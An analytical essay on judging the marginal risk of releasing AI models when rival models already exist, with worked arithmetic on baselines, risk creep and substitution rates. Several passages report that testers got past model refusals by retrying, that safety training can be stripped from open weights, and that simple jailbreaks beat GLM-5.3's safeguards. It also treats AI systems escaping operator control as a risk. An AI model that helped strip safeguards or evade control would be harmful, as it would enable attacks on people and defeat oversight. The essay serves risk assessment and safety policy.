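# Assessing a model release's marginal risk when substitutes already exist

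## The claim that others can already do it

The marginal risk of releasing an AI model is the difference in risk between a world with the release and a stated baseline, such as a world in which the developer keeps the model to itself and nothing else changes. Marginal risk matters most for models that could help someone do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Developers of such models often argue that a release is acceptable because other models or tools can already do what theirs can, so the same harm would be possible without it. This argument is the no-difference defence. People often judge everyday cases the same way, and few would blame a librarian for shelving a chemistry textbook that every other library in the country holds. But the defence also raises an old dispute in law and moral philosophy about people who contribute to harms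 that would have happened anyway.

### Releases and safeguards

A release makes a model usable by people outside the developer. In a hosted release, the developer runs the model on computers it controls, and users send requests through a website or an API, a channel for requests from other software. A restricted release works the same way but admits only approved users. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to the August 2026 article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, avoid calling such models "open-source" because developers often withhold the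 training data and code.

Developers also combine these forms. When the Chinese developer Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Publishing the weights is the only step in such a sequence that a developer cannot reverse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, contrasts this with keeping a model closed, which a developer can reverse at any time.

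Safeguards are measures that make a model harder to misuse or steal. Some are built into the weights, chiefly the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Others, which work only while the developer controls access to the model, are input and output filters, identity checks on users, monitoring, bans, and security against theft. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), notes that open-weight developers permanently lose this second group, and that users with the weights can often undo refusal training easily. When AISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Attackers don't even need the skill to remove safeguards themselves because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one professional team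 can strip them and republish the altered model for everyone else.

Two equally capable models may differ greatly in how well they substitute for the model being released. A hosted model with good filters and an open-weight model without them might score the same on every test, but a would-be attacker would much prefer the open-weight model.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses a model to cause. Accidents are harms nobody intends, such as when a model gives dangerous health advice or encourages a suicidal user. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. The no-difference defence applies much better to some of these risks than to others.

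The claim that others can already do it fits misuse best, because a person with a purpose can pick another tool if one is missing. Accidents don't involve that kind of choice. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that accident risk probably grows with the number of people exposed, so a second faulty model adds harm even if the first is already on the market. It would add none if it only took users from an equally faulty rival. Open weights add another route to accidents. Tse and colleagues describe users who fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data, and unintentionally weaken its safety training.

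The defence looks even weaker for loss of control. Williams and colleagues observe that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of such an event, two could double it. If the risks are independent, the exact figure is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, and it could be higher if the two systems interacted. This result depends on the number of risky models in use, however they were released. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse than hosted access does.

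### The defence in premises

Set out in full, the no-difference defence runs as follows.

1. A substitute exists: another model, tool or source could serve the same harmful purpose.
2. The people who would do harm with the new model can get the substitute, and would use it if the developer held the new model back.
3. So the outcome is the same with the release as without it.
4. An act that leaves the outcome the same needs no restriction and earns no blame.
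5. So the release needs no restriction, and the developer earns no blame for it.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual. Benchmarks can show that a rival model has the same abilities, but not that an extortion gang which would have used the new model would have bothered to find the rival. Premise 4 is a claim about ethics and law, so model testing cannot establish it. Someone could accept every factual step and still think that a developer who supplies an attacker has done something wrong.

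The AI company Thinking Machines used the defence to justify publishing the weights of its Inkling model on 15 July 2026. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company ran its own evaluations and gave four outside organisations early access. It also fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and tested their biological, chemical and hacking abilities, which remained comparable to those of existing open-weight models. The company concluded that Inkling does not meaningfully broaden access to dangerous capabilities, "as models of comparable or greater strength in these domains are already downloadable". Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about uplift.

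This is fairly good evidence for premise 1. In the model card's benchmark results, Inkling scores well below the open-weight GLM-5.2 on one test of computer work, 63.8% against 82.7%, though the test measures general ability rather than dangerous ability. The company gives less support for premise 2. It says that the rival models can be downloaded, and that Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, its customisability and its accessibility did not seem to make harm much easier. Thinking Machines also does not rely on the comparison alone. It calls a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous ability "important but not sufficient", and it expects the balance to change as its models get closer to that frontier.

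OpenAI had reasoned in a similar way a year earlier about gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, among others. They gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to "differential harm", the change in malicious capability relative to existing technology, reasoning that a developer has no meaningful way to intervene after publishing weights. This reason is slightly odd, because if a mistake is permanent, one might equally want to look harder at the absolute risk, the whole risk of harm involving the model whatever else exists. Wallace and colleagues presented the comparison as only one input to OpenAI's decision.

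Advocates of open weights in general make a looser version of the argument. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, sums up their view as the belief that bad people will get open-weight AI regardless, so good people had better have it too.

In public, the industry prefers a different argument, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Microsoft, Meta and many other companies signed, makes this argument while conceding that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Anthropic, which did not sign, replied that attackers might gain more than defenders, especially in biology, and that testing before release should settle the matter.

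If a release gives attackers nothing because they can already download an equally good model, it is hard to argue that the release helps defenders, who can download that model too. Both claims could be true if defenders are choosier than attackers about, say, a model's licence or country of origin. But the developer would have to show this, and attackers might be just as choosy.

### Three questions in one

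Inferring "no blame" from "the outcome is the same" conflates questions that need separate answers. One is how much risk the release adds. Answering it requires forecasting the probability of harm with and without the release and taking the difference.

Whether the release is a cause of a particular harm depends on how that harm came about. Suppose an attacker uses model A to shut down a hospital's computers when an equally good model B is also available to download. A's release may have added almost no risk, but the attacker still used A, so a good account of the attack would include it.

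Whether a developer should face blame, a fine or damages for a harm is a separate question. A developer who caused the harm may owe nothing if it took every sensible precaution. It may also be liable even if its actions made no difference to the outcome. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can say that its own precautions would have changed nothing, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each of them liable.

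### Two labs

A simple invented case keeps these questions apart. Two labs, A and B, have each built a model with the same dangerous ability, and each must decide whether to release it. The yearly chance of a catastrophe depends on their choices like this:

| Who releases | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Neither lab | 1% |
| Lab A only | 10% |
| Lab B only | 10% |
| Both labs | 10% |

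If B releases, A's release adds 10 − 10 = 0 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and the same is true of B's release if A releases. Each lab can therefore truthfully say that its own release made no difference. But the two releases together add 10 − 1 = 9 points. If the yearly chance stays constant and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years rises from just under 10% to about 65%.

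Each lab's contribution depends on what the other does, so adding the two contributions, each measured against the other's release, does not give the effect of both. If A thinks B will release with probability *p*, A should expect to add (1 − *p*) × 9 points of risk. At *p* = 0.8 that is 1.8 points, and at *p* = 1 it is zero. If each lab is certain that the other will release, each sees its own release as harmless, both release, and both forecasts turn out to be correct.

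The case favors the labs by treating the models as perfect substitutes, as if anyone who would misuse one would misuse the other just as successfully. That is seldom quite true of misuse, and it is plainly false of the two models that each have a separate 1% chance of escaping control, because each release adds its own risk. Granting the labs premises 1 to 3 tests whether the conclusion follows even then.

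### How close the substitutes are now

Real developers vary in how close they come to the labs' position, and much depends on the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. In general ability, the open-weight models are months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each leading open-weight model's score and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

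General scores are a poor guide to dangerous abilities. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on one broad index, against 63 for the leading closed model. It finished slightly ahead of the closed Claude Mythos 5 on a test of finding software flaws, but scored 54.4% against 78.0% on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports all these figures, and the hacking scores come from Z.ai's own testing.

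For hacking as a whole, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models from the first half of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as of October. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that the earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. None of these comparisons includes models that labs keep private, so the lag behind the true frontier may be longer.

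A developer whose open-weight model trails Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 in the relevant ability can therefore point to a real substitute, as Thinking Machines did. A developer that published the weights of today's best closed model could not, because the model's closest rivals in ability would be hosted models with safeguards, and an equally capable model without safeguards would probably be some months away. The developer could argue at most that the harm would have come later anyway. AISI treats those months as time for defenders to prepare, and they can matter a good deal. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users.

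## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Unlike absolute risk, marginal risk is measured relative to a baseline, so the choice of baseline can determine the result before anyone runs a test. Nearly any leading model released today adds a great deal of risk compared with the hacking tools of 2023, but many of the same models add little compared with GLM-5.3.

Developers have a practical reason to prefer measuring marginal risk. Williams and colleagues note that catastrophes are rare, depend on context and have left little evidence, so nobody can estimate a model's absolute risk well. Comparing two models is easier, even when both probabilities are uncertain. But a comparison expressed as a proportion can mislead. Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.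 Likewise, saying that a model is 10% riskier than its rival means little without an estimate of the rival's risk.

### Kapoor and Bommasani's framework

Nuclear engineers and transport regulators already used marginal risk when Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, put it at the centre of the debate over open weights. The US government was then preparing a report on such models, and researchers disagreed about how dangerous they were. Some had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Others replied that the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues thought the two sides were answering different questions, and proposed that any study of deliberate misuse should go through six steps:

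1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is, since a lone hacker and a state have different means.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, such as spam filters or laws against distributing abuse images.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to this risk. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds nothing, and an email filter may catch a phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it.
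5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new, perhaps by using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that research at the time could not establish the marginal risk of open models for most kinds of misuse. This is weaker than a finding that the risk was low, and a developer who cited the paper as proof of safety would greatly overstate its conclusion.

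"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses marginal risk in two cases. It rates the risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had long had free tools for the job, there was no known case of criminals successfully using open models for it, and defenders could use the models too. It rates the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, even though Photoshop had existed for decades and a Telegram bot had already produced over 100,000 such images of women. Open models let people with no particular skill make images of a specific person, sometimes on a phone. A release can therefore add considerable risk even when a substitute has existed for years, if the substitute takes more skill or effort.

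The verdict on software flaws is out of date. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. GLM-5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox put both assumptions in doubt. The sixth step is roughly meant for cases like this, since it lets a reader see which assumption failed.

Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the framework as a complete guide to release decisions. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, and it covers only risks that someone has already thought of. It also leaves the choice of baseline open. Kapoor and colleagues mention web search, closed models and hypothetical alternatives such as releasing the same model through an API.

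### Four possible baselines

An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a criminal group would have an 11% chance of completing an attack with a new model's help.

| What the group would otherwise use | Its chance of success | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 2% | 9 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 3% | 8 points |
| The developer's previous model | 8% | 3 points |
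| The best rival model | 10% | 1 point |

All four figures in the last column are correct, and a developer could truthfully publish any of them.

The no-AI baseline is what people could do with search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate it. Analysts break an attack into parameters, use historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review to estimate each one for a world without language models, and then estimate how much language models change the result. The method works for crimes that have a historical record, but it is harder to apply to loss of control, because that risk does not exist without AI.

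A fixed past year is a similar baseline, except that it allows for the AI that existed then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in a footnote to its threshold for models that could stand in for rare experts in designing new chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do what would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. A better rival model in 2026 therefore does not make the threshold harder to cross.

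A developer can easily compare a new model with its own previous one, because it has both and can run the same tests on them. This comparison is a sensible way to decide when to do a new risk analysis. Anthropic's policy, for instance, requires one when the company publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. But the comparison is a weak standard of safety, because the previous model may itself have been too dangerous.

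The argument that a release makes no difference depends on comparing the model with its best rival. Tse and colleagues use this baseline in their proposal for open-weight releases. A model that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring; one at the same level would get standardised testing; and one well below it would get simplified tests and self-governance. Oddly, a developer could move a model from the strictest treatment to the lightest just by waiting for closed models to improve. That might be reasonable if the closed models were equally easy to misuse, but they usually have safeguards that an open-weight model lacks. Tse and colleagues concede that a comparison at release cannot establish how much harm will follow.

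*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen count 2023-level technology as pre-AI, which is a little loose given how many people were using chatbots by then. More importantly, a pre-AI baseline stays fixed, while a post-AI baseline rises with every more dangerous release. Alaga and Chen also reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which type of baseline they refer to.

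### How small increases add up

Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe starts at 1%, and every developer follows a rule that lets each release raise the current risk by up to a tenth. If each release uses its full allowance, the risk after *n* releases is 1% × 1.1ⁿ. It passes 2% with the eighth release and reaches about 6.7% with the twentieth.

| Releases | Each adds 10% of the present risk | Each adds 0.1 points | Total may never exceed the start by over 10% |
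|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.1% |

The three rules set the same limit for the first release. Under the 10% rule, the twentieth developer adds 0.6 percentage points, six times as much as the first, while keeping to the same limit as everyone else. Allowing each release a fixed number of points slows the growth in total risk but doesn't stop it.

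Not every real release would use the full allowance, and many add no risk because something more dangerous is already available. The growth comes from releases at or near the limit, and any developer can make one, even in good faith. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers at a minimum to identify "substantial" increases in marginal risk, defined as anything greater than detectable. If the tests could not detect an increase of under 10%, all twenty releases would pass.

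Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". They are especially firm about open-weight models, because a downloaded model stays in the baseline permanently. They therefore reject any rule that judges an open-weight release only by comparison with the developer's last one.

This worry is now fairly standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by over 100 experts, says that increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk even when each increase looks acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, calls this "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), and adds that one irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everybody. *Open Problems in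 Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI with older safety-critical industries, most of which use criteria set within a stable baseline to judge the risk that remains after safeguards. If baselines shift, absolute risk could rise across the field without anyone detecting it.

None of these sources shows that risk has compounded in this way. The arithmetic describes only what a rule permits. Measuring whether risk has compounded would require estimates of absolute risk, which marginal analysis lets developers avoid making.

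### The case for a moving baseline

The best argument for a moving baseline is that it fits the decision a developer faces. If a developer decides in December 2026 not to release a model, GLM-5.3 will still be available. A baseline fixed at 2023 would flag a mediocre open-weight model as a large increase in risk even if no attacker would bother to use it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could handicap careful developers while others continue with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

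Anthropic gave a similar reason for changing its policy. The earlier version committed the company to keeping its models' absolute risk acceptable whatever other developers did. In the current version, Anthropic argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if the least careful developers then set the pace of development.

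I think this argument is right about the decision and wrong about the baseline that developers usually draw from it.

The relevant comparison is between what happens if the developer releases the model and what happens if it does not, including how other developers respond. Under the 10% rule, the first release appears to add 0.1 percentage points. But if the first developer had held back and the other nineteen had still each added 10%, the risk would have ended at 6.1% instead of 6.7%. The first release therefore added about 0.6 points, because it raised the level to which each later 10% increase applied.

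Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the risk they expect competitors to create, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to, as the two labs did.

A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* rejects the concept of marginal risk. Its example is a virus laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and it questions whether a second careless laboratory would make this any more acceptable. It would not, but a correct calculation of marginal risk supports the same conclusion, because each laboratory adds nearly a full percentage point to the monthly risk whatever the other does. Two models that might each escape control add risk in the same way. The analogy is a valid objection to people who call their own contribution small merely because others are dangerous too.

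In the discussion under the post, its author argues that with only three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be just three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter disputes this by supposing three developers with an independent risk of 80% each. The author's estimate is about right when the risks are small. With three independent risks of 1%, the total is 2.97%, and removing one developer cuts it by about a third. But with three risks of 80%, the total is 99.2%, and removing one still leaves 96%. A developer's marginal risk therefore looks smaller when the other developers are more dangerous, which is a poor property for a safety test.

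Better defences are the other main hope. If each release raised the total risk by 10%, defenders would need to cut it by about 9% between releases to cancel the increase. Over twenty releases, they would need to cut it by 85% overall. This is conceivable for hacking, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a Google tool that reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a software flaw in 2025. But the report finds little concrete evidence that most measures to make society more resilient work against AI risks. It also cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

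Even if defences do improve that fast, this is no reason to prefer a moving baseline, because comparing today's total risk, with today's defences, against the total in 2023 will show whether defenders have kept up.

### Fixed years, caps and double reporting

A fixed reference year stops the baseline from drifting. The Forum's complaint that this handicaps careful developers is about what to do with the result, since a company can measure its model against the 2023 baseline and still decide that withholding it would achieve nothing. A bigger problem is that the comparison gets harder to run over time. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of closed models regularly retire old ones, although open-weight models from 2023, such as Llama 2, remain available. A fixed year also doesn't limit total risk if each model is assessed separately. Twenty models that each add an independent 0.1 points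 of accident risk to the 2023 level would all pass a 0.1-point limit, but together would add nearly 2 points.

A cap on cumulative risk deals with this directly. If the cap were 3% in the example of 10% steps, the first eleven releases would pass and the twelfth would fail. The twelfth developer could fairly complain that it had followed the same rule as the others. Someone with authority over every developer would therefore have to decide how to divide the allowance. A cap also depends on an estimate of absolute risk, which is the hardest figure to get. Raman and colleagues advise setting thresholds well below the intolerable level, which would help with the uncertainty. Alaga and Chen propose a less formal approach, in which developers prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

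Reporting both absolute and marginal risk is much easier. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution is limited. If it finds that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal analysis to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models compare with competitors' and what role the comparison played in its decision. When that analysis plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These rules make creeping risk easier to notice, but they do not stop it, and Anthropic itself decides whether the industry-wide risk is high.

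Developers could start reporting both figures now, using a fixed year as the second baseline. Only a cap would stop the growth, and no single developer can impose one on the others.

### At least as safe as the existing system

European transport regulation has a stricter rule, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, for "globally at least as good". As Williams and colleagues explain, a new system "must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art". This baseline moves too, but the rule allows no increase in risk from one system to the next. In the arithmetic above, each step would multiply the risk by at most 1 instead of 1.1, so after twenty steps it would be no higher than at the start. If a new system is safer than the old one, the baseline for the next becomes stricter.

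The Frontier Model Forum suggests a superficially similar approach for AI, in which developers commit to safety standards as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline and share enough information for others to do the same. But a developer outside the commitment could release something more dangerous and lower the baseline to its own level. In aviation, by contrast, Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

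The transport rule also suits cases where the new system replaces the old one. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies marginal risk in that setting, comparing an AI system before deployment with the existing process it would replace. A railway that retires its old signalling also removes the old risk. But when a developer publishes a model no more dangerous than GLM-5.3, people can still download GLM-5.3, so the total risk stays level only if everyone who misuses the new model would otherwise have misused GLM-5.3.

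## When one model replaces another and when it does not

Few models are perfect substitutes for each other, so a release usually makes some difference to the outcome even when a substitute exists. The size of that difference depends mainly on how many would-be attackers would otherwise use the substitute and how well it would work for them.

### Partial substitutes

Suppose *N* attackers would each attempt the same kind of attack with a new model, A. If the developer held A back, a share *s* of them would use the substitute, B, and the rest would go ahead with neither. This share is the substitution rate. Let *pA*, *pB* and *p0* be an attacker's chances of success with A, with B and with neither. The release then adds this many successful attacks:

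Added successes = *N* × [*s*(*pA* − *pB*) + (1 − *s*)(*pA* − *p0*)]

The first term covers the attackers who would have switched and so gain only the difference between the two models. The second term covers all other attackers, who gain the full advantage of A over ordinary tools.

In an example with 100 attempts, 90% of attackers would use B if A were unavailable, and the chance of success is 5% with A, 4% with B and 1% with neither. Releasing A adds 100 × 0.9 × 1% = 0.9 successes among attackers who would have switched to B and 100 × 0.1 × 4% = 0.4 among the rest, for a total of 1.3. If no substitute existed, the release would add 4. The substitute therefore removes about two thirds of the added harm, and the 10% of attackers who would not have switched account for nearly a third of what remains.

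The next table keeps *N*, *pA* and *p0* the same and varies the other two.

| Share who would switch | B succeeds 2% of the time | 4% | 5% | 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

If B is no better than A, releasing A adds no successes only when B is equally good and every attacker would switch to it. A developer who proves that a rival model is just as capable therefore still has to prove that attackers would switch. With equal models and a substitution rate of 50%, the release still adds 2 successes, half as many as it would with no substitute.

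If B is better than A, the sum can reach zero sooner. At a substitution rate of 90%, it does so when B succeeds about 5.4% of the time. Above that success rate, the release prevents attacks because it draws people away from a more effective tool. This is possible, but a developer should be slow to claim it, because attackers who choose the worse of two available tools have often not heard of the better one, so they are the least likely to have switched to it.

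A developer could also argue that 0.4 added successes is close enough to zero. That is probably true for credit card fraud, but not for attacks that could each kill thousands of people.

The formula leaves out several effects, and most of these omissions make the release look safer than it is. It holds the number of attempts fixed, but a new model may attract people who would otherwise have tried nothing. If 40 newcomers each have a 5% chance of success, they add 2 expected successes to the original 1.3. The formula also counts every success as equally damaging. If each success with A did 20% more damage than a success by other means, the release would add the equivalent of 2.3 successes rather than 1.3.

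A cheaper model can also increase the number of attempts, just as extra supply in a fuel market lowers the price and raises consumption. AISI estimated that one long run at a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro made less progress per run, but a cheap model can add harm even when a better, more expensive one is available.

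### Whether attackers know about the substitute

According to Williams and colleagues, when a company cuts its safeguards to match an equally capable rival's, misuse risk stays level only if attackers know about the rival model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from having both. They rate the first two conditions "questionable" and the third "unlikely", based on argument rather than data about attackers. The same conditions apply to a model release, because in both cases the company is counting on attackers having another model to use.

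Attackers who follow the news would very likely know about GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result that the security firm Irregular had recorded from an openly available model. Anthropic and CAISI have also published assessments of its hacking abilities. Anyone who warns the public about a dangerous model also tells attackers which one to download, and only one member of a criminal gang has to read the warning for the whole gang to learn about the model.

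Other attackers know much less. Williams and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon. The terrorist might not know which model is the riskiest, and might use a better-known but less capable one. If the developer of that model then weakened its safeguards, the terrorist would be more likely to succeed, even though a more capable model was already available.

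The substitution rate seems to depend on who releases the model. A famous company reaches people who would never have searched for an alternative, so it should assume a lower rate. An obscure developer can more reasonably assume a higher one, because an attacker resourceful enough to find its model would probably have found GLM-5.3 too.

### Whether they can switch easily

Switching between two hosted models can take minutes. Open-weight models are harder to use, and Williams and colleagues think that moving from a closed model to an open one might be fairly difficult for some attackers, who may lack the computing power or struggle to set the model up. They may also already be using a product from the closed model's developer.

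Tse and colleagues make a similar point about the largest open-weight models. Running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. Z.ai, which co-wrote this assessment, makes one of those models and has an interest in the conclusion. But if their conclusion is right, anyone releasing a model that is easier to run has a weaker case that the release makes no difference, because an amateur who cannot run GLM-5.3 cannot use it as a substitute.

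Attackers can get around the difficulty by renting an open-weight model from a company that hosts it, as AISI did for its tests, although the company could still filter requests or ban users. They can also download a version that somebody else has already stripped of its safeguards. For an organised group, a few days of setup is a small part of the effort an attack takes.

A single substitution rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose 20 professionals would all switch, but only half of 80 amateurs would, for an overall rate of 60%. If the two models are equally capable, the release adds nothing to what the professionals can do, but at the earlier chances of success it adds an expected 1.6 successes by amateurs. A developer who studied only the professionals would miss this increase.

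### Whether attackers gain from having both

The formula treats A and B as alternatives, but an attacker could use them together. Williams and colleagues think different models probably have complementary strengths. They cite a 2024 paper in which Jones and colleagues found that people can misuse combinations of models that are each safe alone.

Close competitors often have uneven abilities, as GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos 5 do in hacking. An attacker with access to both could use each for the tasks it does better. But if model B is at least as good as model A at every stage of an attack and never refuses, A gives the attacker little more than a second opinion. This may be roughly true of models from different generations.

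Suppose attackers succeed 5% of the time with B, 4% with A and 7% with both. If all 100 attackers would otherwise have used B, then by the formula, releasing A prevents one successful attack. But if they use both models, the release adds two. A would still easily pass the comparison with the best rival model, because it is worse than B.

This condition is also in tension with the other two. Attackers who know about both models and can easily switch between them are also the ones who can most easily combine them. Evidence that the substitution rate is close to 100% therefore makes it harder to maintain that nobody gains from having both. Raman and colleagues advise developers to test how models interact as well as what each can do alone. A developer using the no-difference defence has a particular reason to test interactions, since it has already named the model that attackers would combine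 with its own.

### Equal ability at the harmful task

Williams and colleagues apply their conditions to models of equal capability. They should examine this assumption more closely, because two models can perform similarly on one measure and very differently on another that matters more to an attacker.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, is a good example. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets from a known flaw towards a working attack. The test covers 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, well above GLM-5.2's 24%. But it never reached the highest level, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target. The leading models reached that level for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

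The same testers tried Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models completed it in six or seven. Kimi K3 could thus partly substitute for those models in attacks on small, poorly defended networks, but not at all in the hardest browser attacks. Its overall score averages the two cases, so a developer who cited that score would have obscured the difference.

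Lags measured in months vary with the task in the same way. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind the best closed models on short tests of individual hacking skills, but about seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tests, though the simulations are closer to what a real intruder has to do.

Many crimes do not need the best model, which supports the defence. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying that capable mid-tier systems can give malicious groups a meaningful advantage. So for writing phishing emails, *pB* may be practically equal to *pA* even if B is a year old. The defence is strongest for common, undemanding crimes and weakens as attacks get harder and,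 often, more destructive.

### Equal safeguards

An attacker's chance of success also depends on whether the model cooperates. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, and more determined attackers might do better against Claude. Even so, one would expect a large gap between a hosted model and one that anyone can modify.

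Hosted models also differ from each other in how often they refuse forbidden requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests that tried to get around the models' refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, and OpenAI adds filters and monitoring.

Comparing only the models' abilities can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of marginal risk. Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% with ordinary tools to 10%, and points to an equally capable hosted model. If the hosted model's safeguards stop 90% of attackers, who then fall back on ordinary tools, its users succeed 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9% of the time. At a substitution rate of 90%, the release adds 8.2 successes per 100 attempts,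 but a developer who ignored the safeguards would have calculated 0.9.

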